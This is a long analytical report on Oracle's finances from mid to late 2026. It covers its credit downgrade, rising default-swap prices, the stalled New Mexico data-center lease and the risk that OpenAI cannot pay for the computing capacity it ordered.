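The downgrade caused little alarm. Oracle's shares rose 2.7 percent on 9 July, the day S&P announced it, according to Bolsamania's *S&P deja a Oracle a un solo escalón del bono basura* (2026). Investors had known about the spending plan for a month, and bond prices already reflected more risk than the old rating suggested. But the shares fell nearly 6 percent on 16 July, and the next day Oracle's swaps closed at 198.23 basis points, just above their March record.

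By 4 August the shares were at $129 and the swaps had recently reached 215 basis points, the highest in 18 years. Under the same formula and 40 percent recovery rate used for the March price, that level implies a 16 percent chance of default within five years, up from 15 percent in March. Oracle's bonds yielded 7 to 8 percent, which Ranganathan called normal for debt below investment grade.

Ranganathan also wrote that the share price had halved since June. Much of that fall seems to have come before Oracle reported its results. The shares were then up only about 4 percent for the year, at around $200, so they lost a little over a third of their value between the report and early August.

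To raise $20 billion at $129 a share, Oracle would have to issue 155 million shares, equal to about 5 percent of its existing shares. At $200 a share, it would have to issue 100 million.

### The argument over a fallen angel

Lindsay Tyler, a credit analyst at Morgan Stanley, said on a podcast on 31 July that Oracle might have two ratings at the bottom of investment grade by the end of the year. She called investors' questions about a fall to junk "justifiable" and described the danger as "not immediate" but "a medium-term risk" that depended on whether Oracle could finish its data centers and earn money from them. By 6 December only S&P had lowered its rating.

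The investment firm Neuberger Berman kept its Oracle bonds. David Brown, a senior portfolio manager there, agreed that Oracle had "the most strained balance sheet within the sector" but believed its management was committed to an investment-grade rating and would act accordingly. Oracle has repeated that commitment on its earnings calls.

Oracle has ways to keep its promise. Suspending the dividend would save $5.8 billion a year, nearly twice the $3 billion margin below S&P's limit. Cutting share buybacks further would save little, because Oracle had already reduced them from $600 million in fiscal 2025 to $95 million in fiscal 2026. It can also sell more shares, which S&P expects it to do after 2026 if its finances weaken. Oracle says it can delay some of its capital expenditure too, but that would postpone the revenue it needs to reduce its leverage. All of these measures put lenders ahead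 of shareholders, the largest of whom is Ellison.

Brad Briner, the North Carolina state treasurer, whose office oversees public pension money, was less comfortable relying on Ellison. He told Ranganathan that Ellison had bet the company a few times before and won, but that bondholders "get the downside risks but don't get as much upside." If the data centers succeed, a bondholder receives only interest and principal. Neuberger's confidence in Oracle's intentions is not quite enough, because management could want to keep the rating and still lose it if OpenAI paid late or several sites opened behind schedule. Either would reduce EBITDA while the debt remained.

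Dubitsky (2026) argues in *AI Patient Zero* that Oracle's ratings are six steps too high, and puts its leverage at 9.3. Adding the discounted value of Oracle's future leases, about $160 billion, to its borrowings gives a similar figure of 9.7 times fiscal 2026 EBITDA. But that calculation includes the rent on buildings that have not opened and leaves out everything Oracle will earn in them. This would be reasonable if the customers never paid, but it is much too harsh if they do.

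## September to November 2026: faster growth and a stalled site in New Mexico

On 10 September 2026 Oracle reported that cloud infrastructure revenue had grown 121 percent in a year, up from 93 percent in the spring quarter. Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that Oracle had told the developer of its New Mexico site that it might delay rent payments. By late November, it cost at least two-thirds more to insure Oracle's debt than it had in early August.

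### The September results

The results covered June to August, the first quarter of fiscal 2027. Oracle (2026) reported revenue of $19.3 billion, up 30 percent from a year earlier, including $7.4 billion from cloud infrastructure. Adjusted earnings were $1.92 a share, compared with the $1.74 analysts had expected. Oracle delivered 850 megawatts of AI capacity, almost three times as much as in the spring. Constellation Research reported that 131,000 of the more than 300,000 chips involved went to Abilene.

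The accounts also gave the best support so far for Magouyrk's claim that AI chips earn a gross margin of 30 to 40 percent. Compared with a year earlier, cloud and software revenue was $4.25 billion higher and the direct costs were $2.79 billion higher:

($4.25 billion − $2.79 billion) ÷ $4.25 billion = 34 percent

In March, the same calculation gave a wide range for the margin on added cloud infrastructure revenue, because other products had contributed much of the growth. This time they added only about $0.2 billion. If their costs did not change, that margin was about 31 percent. If the spring job cuts had reduced the software business's costs, the margin was lower, because infrastructure would account for more of the added cost. Interest rose by $0.5 billion, about a third of the added gross profit.

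Oracle's contracted backlog reached $664 billion, up $26 billion since May, the smallest quarterly increase in a year. Leases that had not yet begun rose by $28 billion to $288 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026).

Oracle now expected revenue of "at least" $90 billion for fiscal 2027. Even if the autumn quarter came in at the top of its forecast, reaching that total would require revenue to grow about 35 percent in the second half of the fiscal year, which depended on data centers opening on time.

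### How customers paid for much of the equipment

Oracle spent $28.5 billion on capital expenditure in three months, more than in the whole of fiscal 2025. It reported a much smaller "net cash outlay":

$28.50 billion + $0.83 billion − $11.36 billion = $17.97 billion

The $0.83 billion is short-term financing for equipment that Oracle repaid during the quarter. The $11.36 billion is money that customers paid in advance.

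Those prepayments count as cash from operations, which is why that figure nearly tripled to a record $23.1 billion:

| June to August 2026 | As reported | Without prepayments |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | $23.1 billion | $11.7 billion |
| Growth over a year earlier | 184% | 44% |
| Free cash flow | −$5.4 billion | −$16.8 billion |

The left-hand column shows how much outside money Oracle needed that quarter. The right-hand column is a better guide to what the business earns, because Oracle still has to supply the computing that customers have already paid for.

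Dubitsky, a critic of Oracle's credit ratings, argues that prepayments should be excluded from operating cash flow. Oracle's accounts describe them as having a "significant financing component", which means that customers paid so early that accounting rules treat the arrangement partly as a loan. This is a fair reason to be cautious about the growth rate. But Oracle repays the loan by providing computing, so it does not owe cash on a fixed date. The main danger is late delivery, since a customer that has already paid could demand compensation.

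In June, Oracle had said customers would cover up to $25 billion of its fiscal 2027 spending. They supplied 45 percent of that in the first quarter, so the plan looked more realistic in September than it had in June.

### The $20 billion share sale

Oracle also finished selling the $20 billion of ordinary shares it had authorized in February. The table shows where its cash came from and went, including a small amount of restricted cash:

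| June to August 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash at the start | $31.3 billion |
| Cash from operations, without prepayments | +$11.7 billion |
| Customer prepayments | +$11.4 billion |
| New shares, after commissions | +$19.9 billion |
| Capital expenditure | −$28.5 billion |
| Debt repaid | −$4.2 billion |
| Dividends | −$1.6 billion |
| Other | −$1.1 billion |
| Cash at the end | $38.9 billion |

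Lenders gained the most from the share sale. Oracle's borrowings minus its cash and securities fell from $97.6 billion to $88.3 billion, and without the new shares they would have risen to about $108 billion. The ratio of borrowings to the previous twelve months' EBITDA also fell, from 4.3 to 3.7, though mainly because earnings grew.

This extra safety left shareholders with a smaller part of each dollar of profit. Net profit rose 63 percent, but profit per share rose 55 percent, partly because of the new shares and partly because of preferred stock dividends. The full effect will be larger, since Oracle sold the shares during the quarter and the average share count includes them for only part of it.

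### Project Jupiter

The New Mexico campus, known as Project Jupiter, is one of the Stargate sites Oracle is leasing to serve OpenAI. Stack Infrastructure, which Blue Owl owns, is developing it. About 20 banks lent roughly $18 billion for the project in 2025.

New Mexicans have fought the project since at least 2025. In the summer of 2026 the state land commissioner rejected part of its plans, which forced delays, according to Peck. The site also needs a natural gas pipeline, whose date slipped to February 2027 after regulatory setbacks, according to *Oracle has $664 billion of AI contracts* (Mark, 2026).

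On 24 September Bloomberg reported that Oracle had sent the developer a force majeure notice. A force majeure clause excuses or postpones a party's obligations under a contract when something beyond its control prevents it from meeting them. Oracle wanted to be able to delay payments if the site failed to open in 2028 as planned. Oracle's shares fell about 4 percent.

Oracle said the same day that "Project Jupiter remains on our planned schedule". It also said the notice was not an exit and that both sides remained aligned, according to Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*.

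Oracle can send a notice and still expect to open on time. Contracts often require a party to give notice soon after a problem arises or lose the right to cite that problem later, so a cautious tenant may send one while it still hopes to catch up. But analysts at RBC Capital Markets wrote that the notice showed Oracle's own assessment of the risk had changed enough "to warrant legal cover".

Mark contrasts the notice with Magouyrk's remark two weeks earlier that anyone who needs "100% achievement of every one of their deliverables" has "a bad plan". Mark treats the contrast as revealing, but a company that expects some sites to run late has good reason to protect itself when one does.

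### What the notice does to the lease

A person familiar with the contract described its terms to Reuters (*Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Oracle cannot terminate the lease under any circumstances, and it is responsible for securing the site's power and paying the cost of the project's debt. Its rent is lower during development and rises after completion.

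The notice extends the period of lower rent. Blue Owl still receives the higher rent for as many years as planned, but those years start later.

The same source gave figures that show what this could cost Blue Owl. It has about $3 billion of its own money in the project, on which it earns 9 percent a year during development and expects about 11 percent afterwards:

$3 billion × (11 percent − 9 percent) = $60 million a year

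That is a small sum for a company spending $28.5 billion a quarter. The payments Oracle postpones could be larger if the full rent also includes money to repay the banks, but the source did not say whether it does. Blue Owl said the notice did not change the financial commitments to the project.

In February, Blue Owl's co-chief executive called such leases "iron clad". If the source is right, this lease is hard to get out of, but the date when full rent begins is less certain than "iron clad" implies.

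The notice also doesn't speed up the power supply. If the site opens a year late, Oracle loses a year of revenue from it, which would matter far more than $60 million. Oracle might also have trouble showing that the delay was beyond its control, because it was responsible for securing power. A regulator's refusal is easier to present as beyond Oracle's control than a late equipment order.

### Bondholders keep the cash and project lenders wait

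Oracle's bondholders want the company to keep its cash until a site is earning money. Johnathan Owen, a portfolio manager at TwentyFour Asset Management, told Peck that nobody wants to make lease payments "on a project that doesn't currently exist". Postponing rent leaves Oracle with more cash to pay interest on its bonds.

The banks that financed Project Jupiter depend on that same money. If full rent starts a year late, the developer will probably refinance the construction loan late too, and the banks' money will be tied up in the project for longer. They would also face the risk that Oracle's credit rating has fallen by then.

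Oracle reportedly has to pay the debt costs during a delay, so the lenders are better protected than they would be if rent were simply suspended. A delay would hurt them mainly by making them wait, unless Oracle failed or disputed what it owed.

### What the loan and bond prices show

According to Mark, the market had marked down the Jupiter loan before the notice became public. Traders were quoting it at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar in September, and the banks' efforts to sell it to other lenders had stalled because of worries about Oracle's borrowing and weaker credit. Dubitsky put the price at 90 cents in November, so the notice seems to have done little lasting damage to it.

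Selling the whole $18 billion at 90 cents on the dollar would cost the banks $1.8 billion. A buyer who paid that price and got the full amount back after three years would earn about 3.6 percentage points a year on top of the loan's normal interest, a large extra return for a loan backed by an investment-grade tenant.

Oracle's own bonds due in 2055 were trading at 77 cents on the dollar after the notice. The price of a long bond reacts more strongly to interest rates, so this discount is less severe than it looks next to the loan's. If the bonds pay 6 percent a year, a buyer at 77 cents would earn about 8.1 percent, only about 2 points more than the stated rate. Some of that increase would come from higher interest rates in general, not from Oracle.

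Bonds for other data centers leased to Oracle also fell on the morning of 24 September, then recovered some of the loss by the end of the day. Investors apparently first read the news as a sign that Oracle might not pay, and later as a narrower dispute about timing.

### The investor day

On 28 October Oracle set targets for fiscal 2030 of at least $225 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating margin of at least 40 percent (Oracle, 2026). It was trying to answer the larger question of when it would stop needing outside money. Meeting both targets would give it at least $90 billion of adjusted operating profit, a little over three times the fiscal 2026 level. Revenue would have to grow about 36 percent a year for three years after fiscal 2027.

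Oracle also said its growth should pay for itself from fiscal 2029, according to dpa-AFX's *Oracle peilt dank KI-Boom hohes Wachstum an* (2026). The $30 billion free cash flow target is for that year. Maxson had previously declined to say when free cash flow would turn positive.

Oracle's shares traded near $130 until 2:20 p.m. and then rose by as much as 13 percent, according to Prior (2026), in *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Adds $40 Billion In Market Value*. Oracle's press release is time-stamped 2:21 p.m. The shares were up about 10 percent around the close, their fourth daily gain in a row.

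wallstreetONLINE's *Umsatzziel treibt Oracle um 10,01 % nach oben* (2026) credited the revenue target, while Prior credited the prospect of a buildout that funds itself. Prior's explanation is more convincing, because investors had worried for a year about Oracle's cash and already had a backlog of $664 billion to reassure them about sales.

Maxson had explained in September why cash should follow quickly once the sites are full. Almost all the spending on a site comes before it opens, so a finished site turns close to 100 percent of its after-tax EBITDA into free cash flow. This supports the date Oracle gave, provided the sites open on time and the company slows new construction. It does not show that the cash will repay the original investment, because most projects with large upfront costs follow the same pattern, including those that lose money.

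The margin target is also open to challenge. According to Koharki, S&P's analysts had described the AI business as having "no moat", meaning that little stops competitors from offering the same service for less. If they are right, Oracle will struggle to keep a 40 percent operating margin while AI infrastructure becomes most of its revenue.

Oracle still had more than a year and a half to finance before fiscal 2029. Within five days of the event it was preparing its $10 billion bond sale.

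### The swaps keep rising

The investor day lowered the price of insuring Oracle's debt only briefly, if at all. The last column uses the same formula and 40 percent recovery rate as for the March price, so it again overstates the actual risk of default.

| Date | Basis points | Implied chance of default in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | 215 | 16% |
| 19 October | 295 | 22% |
| 12 November | about 300 | 22% |
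| Reported early on 25 November | 356 | 26% |
| Reported later on 25 November | 377 | 27% |

The 356 figure comes from 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位* (2026), which called it a record. The item appeared before American markets opened that day, so it must reflect earlier trading. *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default* (Duprey, 2026) gives the higher figure. The two figures could differ because they come from different trading days or different data providers.

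Oracle's shares lost about 26 percent in the month to 28 November, far more than they had gained at the investor day. Some of the alarm in November was about AI borrowers in general, since swaps on SpaceX and CoreWeave also reached records. Swaps on SpaceX cost 296 basis points, less than Oracle's, although SpaceX had only recently become a public company. Duprey attributes the difference largely to SpaceX's $93.5 billion of cash.

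### Which commitments make leverage 9.3?

Dubitsky's estimate that Oracle's true leverage is 9.3 appeared on 19 November, in the middle of this rise. Dubitsky starts with $135 billion of debt, which is about what Oracle owed in August plus the $10 billion of new bonds. Dubitsky then adds about $300 billion of leases and equipment purchase contracts and counts customer prepayments as loans, which brings total obligations to about $515 billion.

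Dividing $515 billion by Oracle's EBITDA for the twelve months to August, about $33.9 billion, gives about 15. Reaching a ratio of 9.3 therefore requires either putting a lower value on payments due far in the future or forecasting higher earnings. The next table uses Oracle's August accounts to show how much each kind of commitment adds. It values future leases as before, at a 6 percent discount rate over 17 years.

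| Commitment | Amount | Leverage including the rows above |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds and other borrowings | $125 billion | 3.7 |
| Customer prepayments received since March | $16 billion | 4.2 |
| Long-term liabilities for leases that have begun | $31 billion | 5.1 |
| Leases that have not begun | $177 billion | 10.3 |

Without the last row, which covers the buildings that have not opened, leverage stays near 5 even if prepayments count as debt. It exceeds 9 only when that row is included.

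There is a good argument for including the leases, because Oracle has signed them and, if the others resemble the one in New Mexico, cannot simply walk away. Dubitsky notes that only one of five flagship campuses is running, with about 8 percent of planned capacity, so most of the rent is still to come.

But Dubitsky's ratio of 9.3 sets future rent against past earnings, which is too harsh if the customers pay. Dubitsky also compares it with a limit of about 3 for an investment-grade company, although the rating agencies set their limits for narrower measures of debt and S&P's limit for Oracle is 4.5. The comparison does not show that Oracle's rating should be six steps lower, because it adds future leases for Oracle alone and keeps the old limit.

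Dubitsky's estimates of what happens if customers pay less than they promised are more useful. If they pay 75 percent, the AI buildout falls about $172 billion short of its costs, and if they pay 25 percent, it falls about $514 billion short. Each percentage point that customers don't pay therefore adds about $6.8 billion to the shortfall. At that rate, the shortfall would be only about $1 billion if customers paid in full.

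So even on a harsh critic's figures, Oracle can roughly meet its commitments if every customer pays in full, but it would have almost nothing to spare. A 10 percent shortfall in payments would leave a gap of about $70 billion, more than half of what Oracle owed in bonds and other borrowings in August. Dubitsky thinks OpenAI accounts for about 45 percent of the backlog. If so, OpenAI alone could cause that gap by paying 22 percent less than it promised.

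## December 2026: can OpenAI pay for what it ordered?

On 4 December 2026 the price of insuring Oracle's debt reached a record, after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's sales had stopped growing. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below an internal target. Its contract with Oracle averages $60 billion a year.

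Oracle's swaps rose 21.27 basis points that day to 384.87, according to 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换利差升至历史新高* (2026). That is nearly twice the March record. In August, swaps on the other large cloud companies cost about 80 basis points, Ranganathan reported. The formula used for the March price now gives a 27 percent chance of default within five years. Coleman (2026), in *ORCL*, puts it at 29 percent, perhaps because of a later price or a different assumed recovery rate. Both estimates, like the March figure, overstate the real risk.

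Oracle's shares fell 7.8 percent, and the yield on its bonds due in 2031 reached 8.47 percent, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, which summarizes a Reuters report. The bonds due in 2036 yielded a record 8.91 percent. Other technology shares also fell, which The Guardian, quoted in Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026), blamed on the OpenAI news.

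Oracle would pay such rates only on new debt, but they raise the return its data centers need to earn. Oracle's model project returned about 16 percent a year after tax, still well above 8.91 percent. With a gross margin of 15 percent instead of 35 percent, it returned about 7 percent, now less than the yield on Oracle's bonds.

### What OpenAI missed

Accounts of the shortfall differ on what OpenAI was measuring. BriefTea wrote that OpenAI had missed its "fourth-quarter revenue goal". EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) said that "quarterly performance" was nearly 20 percent below projections. Another EconoTimes article, *OpenAI Trails Internal Year-End Revenue-Growth Target as 2026 Nears* (2026), published four minutes earlier, explains that the measure is an annualized pace, which is current revenue expressed as a full-year amount.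 A pace of $50 billion a year is about $4.2 billion a month.

The target OpenAI missed was almost certainly for its annualized pace of revenue. The fourth quarter had nearly four weeks left on 4 December, so OpenAI could not yet have missed a revenue goal for the whole quarter. And if a pace of $50 billion was nearly 20 percent too low, the target was about $62 billion, far too much for three months of sales.

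The shortfall is smaller when measured by quarterly revenue than by annualized revenue. If OpenAI had planned for annualized revenue to rise steadily from $50 billion at the end of September to $62 billion at the end of December, its planned revenue for the quarter would have been about $14 billion. If sales stayed flat, it would take in $12.5 billion, 11 percent less than planned, while its annualized revenue at the end of December would be 19 percent below plan.

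EconoTimes reported that the $62 billion was a target for the end of the year. If so, OpenAI still had December to reach it, but it would have needed to raise its pace by about 24 percent in a month, after two months with almost no growth.

Two months is a short time, though, and OpenAI's revenue had grown roughly fivefold before it stalled, from about $10 billion a year when OpenAI signed the Oracle contract in September 2025. The news alarmed Oracle's investors because the contract depends on several more years of fast growth.

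### A smaller share of a larger backlog

OpenAI accounted for around two-thirds of Oracle's $500 billion backlog in October 2025, according to Barchart's *How to react to Oracle's growth forecast*. By the summer of 2026, the backlog had grown to $638 billion and OpenAI's share had fallen to almost half. Based on these rough fractions, OpenAI's part was a little over $300 billion on both dates, while the rest of the backlog approximately doubled.

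Oracle had been trying to reduce this dependence. Magouyrk said in October 2025 that Oracle had signed $65 billion of infrastructure contracts in 30 days, all with customers other than OpenAI. The total included $20 billion from Meta, according to Reuters' *Oracle expects cloud sales of $166 billion by 2030 as business expands* (2025).

The new customers make OpenAI a smaller part of Oracle's future sales, but they do not reduce what Oracle would lose if OpenAI failed to pay. The $300 billion is more than twice Oracle's bonds and other borrowings in August. Colby Stilson, head of fixed income at the investment firm Brown Advisory, told Ranganathan that relying on "revenue yet to come" was more tenuous when the revenue was due from risky companies or companies without positive free cash flow.

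### The yearly bill

If OpenAI's payments were spread evenly, at $60 billion a year, they would exceed its current revenue. They probably start lower, because they should grow as Oracle delivers more capacity, but neither company has published a yearly schedule.

The table shows one possible schedule that adds up to $300 billion. The last column assumes that OpenAI can spend a third of its revenue on Oracle and needs the rest for staff, other computing suppliers and everything else.

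| Year | Payment to Oracle | Revenue OpenAI would need |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $20 billion | $60 billion |
| 2028 | $40 billion | $120 billion |
| 2029 | $60 billion | $180 billion |
| 2030 | $80 billion | $240 billion |
| 2031 | $100 billion | $300 billion |

On this schedule, OpenAI could afford the first year with 20 percent more revenue than it has now. It would then have to double its revenue in 2028, and by 2031 it would need six times its current revenue. If it paid the same amount each year, it would need $180 billion of revenue in 2027, which looks unattainable.

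Delays at Oracle's sites, such as the possible one in New Mexico, may give OpenAI more time to pay. If OpenAI pays only for capacity it has received, a late site would postpone both OpenAI's bill and Oracle's revenue.

There is no sign that the companies had reduced the contract by the summer, since OpenAI's part of the backlog was still around $300 billion.

OpenAI can also pay with investors' money, and it will probably have to, because it told investors in 2025 that it did not expect a profit before 2029. But SoftBank's $30 billion investment in early 2026 would cover only six months of average payments to Oracle, even if OpenAI spent all of it on them.

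A stock-market listing could raise more. The Guardian said the missed targets added to the pressure on OpenAI before a possible listing. Investors were already worried about the listing in June, when Oracle's shares fell amid reports that OpenAI was postponing it, according to a Wallstreetcn headline. Slow sales would make a listing harder at the time when OpenAI most needed outside money.

### If OpenAI paid late

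Oracle could give OpenAI more time to pay. If the companies spread the $300 billion over eight years instead of five, the average annual payment would fall from $60 billion to $37.5 billion. Oracle would also have a customer for more of the term of its leases, which run much longer than five years.

But this would be expensive for Oracle. At a discount rate of 8.5 percent, close to the yield on Oracle's bonds, $300 billion in equal payments is worth about 11 percent less over eight years than over five. Oracle would also have to run the sites on aging chips for three more years at no extra charge.

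Even a short delay in payment would matter in the first years. On the schedule above, if OpenAI paid Oracle six months late in 2027, that would delay $10 billion, as much as Oracle raised from its November bond sale.

Oracle's ability to make OpenAI pay depends on terms that the companies have not made public. Contracts for large amounts of capacity sometimes include a take-or-pay clause, which requires the customer to pay for what it ordered even if it doesn't use it. Other possible protections are deposits, cancellation fees or a guarantee from a richer company. A take-or-pay clause would help Oracle if OpenAI had the money but wanted to order less. It would help much less if OpenAI ran out of money, because Oracle would then be one of many creditors. A deposit or an outside guarantee would protect Oracle better in that case.

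Oracle's newer customer-funded contracts offer better protection, but most of the OpenAI contract came before them.

### Finding other customers

Oracle could rent the capacity to someone else. Microsoft's lease in Abilene and the 20 percent premium on renewed chips suggest this would have been fairly easy in 2026. But OpenAI ordered 4.5 gigawatts, more than five times what Oracle delivered to all its AI customers in its record summer quarter.

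The price would matter as much as the number of customers. The next table uses the earlier illustrative site, with $10 billion of equipment and $4 billion of yearly revenue. It shows how long Oracle would take to recover the cost of the equipment at 8.5 percent interest if a replacement customer paid less from the first day.

| Price compared with the original contract | Years to recover the equipment cost |
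|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.2 |
| 10% lower | 5.0 |
| 25% lower | 7.0 |
| 50% lower | 28 |

In this example, Oracle writes off the equipment over six years. It could manage a 10 percent discount, but at 25 percent it would probably not recover the cost of the chips within their expected life.

### Buying fewer chips

Oracle's best protection may be that it has not yet bought all the equipment, which makes up about two-thirds of a site's cost. Oracle orders much of it late in construction, so if OpenAI asked for less before then, Oracle could cancel or postpone a large part of the spending. It could also send chips meant for OpenAI to other customers.

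The savings could be large. If Oracle borrowed all of the $156 billion TD Cowen estimated the OpenAI contract would require, it would pay about $13 billion a year in interest alone at 8.5 percent. But Oracle has already spent some of the money, and it may not be able to cancel all its orders with suppliers.

Oracle would still owe the rent, and in New Mexico it reportedly cannot end the lease. If its lease commitments work out at about $1.5 billion a year per gigawatt, as assumed for the illustrative site, 4.5 gigawatts would cost about $7 billion a year, more than a fifth of the cash Oracle's operations produced in fiscal 2026. Oracle could probably pay this for a time from the profits of its software business, but it would have less left for interest on its bonds.

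The timing of any shortfall matters a great deal. If OpenAI cut its order before Oracle bought the chips, Oracle would mainly owe rent on the buildings. If OpenAI stopped paying in 2029, Oracle would owe the same rent and also have a lot of used equipment bought with borrowed money.

### The optimists' reply

Oracle's supporters answer that customers want more computing than anyone can supply. In October 2025, Bank of America's Brad Sills wrote that the main question was how quickly Oracle could supply the data centers, Fortune reported. Oracle said much the same in March, and its AI chips were almost fully in use in the summer. If they are right, a smaller order from OpenAI would free up capacity for customers already waiting.

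This argument is strongest if OpenAI is losing sales to competitors, because companies that leave ChatGPT for another AI service still need computing, and the rival may rent it from Oracle. As a sign of stronger competition, 赵 reported that the July release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, raised doubts about whether OpenAI's products could keep up, and that technology shares fell.

If customers are instead spending less on AI than the industry expected, OpenAI's rivals would need less computing too, and Oracle would be looking for tenants in a weak market. Two flat months at one company are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The revenue of OpenAI's main competitors over the same months would be better evidence. If those competitors grew quickly while OpenAI did not, Oracle's chances of finding new tenants would look much better.

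The optimists have a stronger case about the next year. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞's *AI丨甲骨文信用風險指標升至新高 股價瀉逾9%* reported that Oracle's sales over the coming 12 months faced little risk. A rough calculation supports this. The six Abilene buildings that Oracle had delivered by September have about 618 megawatts for computers. At William Blair's estimate of $10 billion per gigawatt, they would bring in about $6 billion a year. That is 7 percent of the $90 billion in revenue Oracle expects in fiscal 2027. It is also about an eighth of OpenAI's current revenue, so OpenAI should be able to pay it.

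### The $225 billion target

Investors have more reason to doubt Oracle's fiscal 2030 revenue target of $225 billion, which the company set in October 2025 and repeated at its investor day a year later. *Oracle 2025 Analyst Meeting*, a CreditSights note (Chalfin and Pugh, 2025), attributed the expected growth mainly to cloud infrastructure and the OpenAI contract.

Oracle (2025) also raised its forecasts for cloud infrastructure at the October meeting:

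| Fiscal year | Cloud infrastructure revenue | Increase over the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $18 billion | |
| 2027 | $34 billion | $16 billion |
| 2028 | $77 billion | $43 billion |
| 2029 | $129 billion | $52 billion |
| 2030 | $166 billion | $37 billion |

Nearly nine-tenths of the planned increase comes after fiscal 2027, so Oracle can have an excellent year now and still miss the target if OpenAI cannot pay later.

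An average year of the OpenAI contract is worth $60 billion, or 27 percent of Oracle's revenue target. The table below shows what would happen in fiscal 2030 if OpenAI used and paid for less, no other customer made up the difference and the rest of Oracle's plan succeeded. It starts from Oracle's target of a 40 percent adjusted operating margin. It also assumes Oracle has already bought the equipment and saves only power and other non-rent running costs, which equal about 11 percent of the lost revenue at the illustrative site.

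| Share of the $60 billion OpenAI pays | Oracle's revenue | Adjusted operating profit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $225 billion | $90 billion |
| 80% | $213 billion | $79 billion |
| 50% | $195 billion | $63 billion |
| 0% | $165 billion | $37 billion |

Without any money from OpenAI, Oracle would still have more than twice its fiscal 2026 revenue, but it would lose nearly 60 percent of its target profit. Profit falls faster than revenue because Oracle still has to pay the rent and write off the chips. The last row is an extreme case, since Oracle would almost certainly find some other customers.

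Oracle's other promises also depend on OpenAI's payments. At the investor day, Oracle forecast that free cash flow would turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028, according to 信報財經新聞's *甲骨文料2030年營收達2250億美元 股價飆逾12%*. Capital expenditure would peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028, and net debt would fall below 3.5 times adjusted EBITDA in fiscal 2029. Oracle also set a $20 billion limit on additional financing, apparently for the period up to fiscal 2030. If OpenAI paid $20 billion less than planned over those years, Oracle would have to find that money elsewhere, cut its spending or exceed the financing limit.

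Coleman gives 14 December as the date of Oracle's next results, which will cover September to November. Oracle may then have to explain how it would respond if OpenAI ordered less. But payments under the $300 billion contract do not begin until 2027, so even a very good quarter would be weak evidence that OpenAI can afford them.

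## How far Oracle's case speaks for other AI builders

By the middle of 2026, seven large technology companies had more than $800 billion of debt and had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun, according to US Federal Reserve figures reported in EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Oracle accounted for roughly a sixth of the debt and a quarter of the leases. The rest belonged to Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom.

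If Oracle is in trouble because it borrowed too much for its size, its case is a poor guide to what will happen to richer AI builders. But if AI data centers don't earn enough to justify their cost, those companies all have the same problem.

### What sets Oracle apart

Oracle has far more debt relative to its earnings than the other big cloud companies. The table shows the ratios Ranganathan compared in August, Oracle's ratio after its summer share sale, and swap prices from the second half of 2026.

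| Company | Debt ÷ EBITDA | Swap price (basis points) | Date of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 4.3 in May, 3.7 in August | 385 | 4 December |
| Alphabet | under 1 | 67 | 27 July |
| Amazon | under 1 | about 80 | early August |
| Microsoft | under 1 | about 80 | early August |
| Meta | under 1 | about 80 | early August |

The figure of 80 is Ranganathan's estimate for Oracle's peers as a group. Swaps on Alphabet, Amazon and Meta rose to new records in October, so the table somewhat overstates the gap. On 27 July, Oracle's swaps cost 215 basis points, about three times as much as Alphabet's.

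A company with little debt can lose money on a data center and still pay its lenders easily, because its shareholders absorb the loss. The same loss could lead rating agencies to downgrade Oracle below investment grade. The investment firm Algebris wrote in June that the other four companies had started the AI buildout with little debt and were "aggressive but defensible", and that Oracle was not.

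Oracle also depends heavily on OpenAI, its largest customer. Unlike Alphabet or Meta, it has few products of its own that could use the chips if OpenAI left.

Oracle also differs less from the other companies in leasing and cash flow than it appears to. Oracle rents its sites, but the other six companies in the Federal Reserve's count had together signed about $740 billion of future leases. Oracle is also no longer the only one spending more cash than it brings in. Alphabet's free cash flow reportedly turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, for the first time in its more than twenty years as a listed company. Oracle's position is much more serious than one bad quarter, though, because its free cash flow was negative for all of fiscal 2026 and again in the summer quarter.

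### Why Oracle could be an early sign

Until 2026, the big cloud companies could pay for most of their data centers from cash flow, but they are now borrowing as Oracle did. Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, about five times as much as in all of 2023. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that this debt's share of investment-grade borrowing by nonfinancial companies rose from less than 6 percent to about 31 percent over the same period. According to Peck, John Atkins, who covers bonds for the data company PitchBook, wrote that Oracle's long-dated bond sale in 2025 had helped start the scramble to borrow.

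The strongest companies also use structures like Oracle's. Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data center in Louisiana belongs to a joint venture in which Blue Owl took an 80 percent stake, so the full debt does not appear in Meta's accounts. The project's bonds were rated A+ but yielded 6.58 percent. Oracle's forty-year bonds, rated four steps lower, yielded only slightly more a few months later. The dates and terms differ, but the comparison suggests that investors wanted extra yield for lending to such a project even with Meta's backing.

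By autumn, companies were seeking similar deals for the chips themselves. In October, 董 reported in *SpaceX、博通、甲骨文密集天量发债！美国债市“挤爆了* that SpaceX wanted about $40 billion to buy Nvidia chips. Broadcom was arranging more than $50 billion for chips that OpenAI would use and another $60 billion for OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Oracle was in talks with the investment firm Apollo and the bank Goldman Sachs about a separate company that would buy chips and lease them to Oracle. Oracle would not have to borrow the money itself, but it would have another long-term bill.

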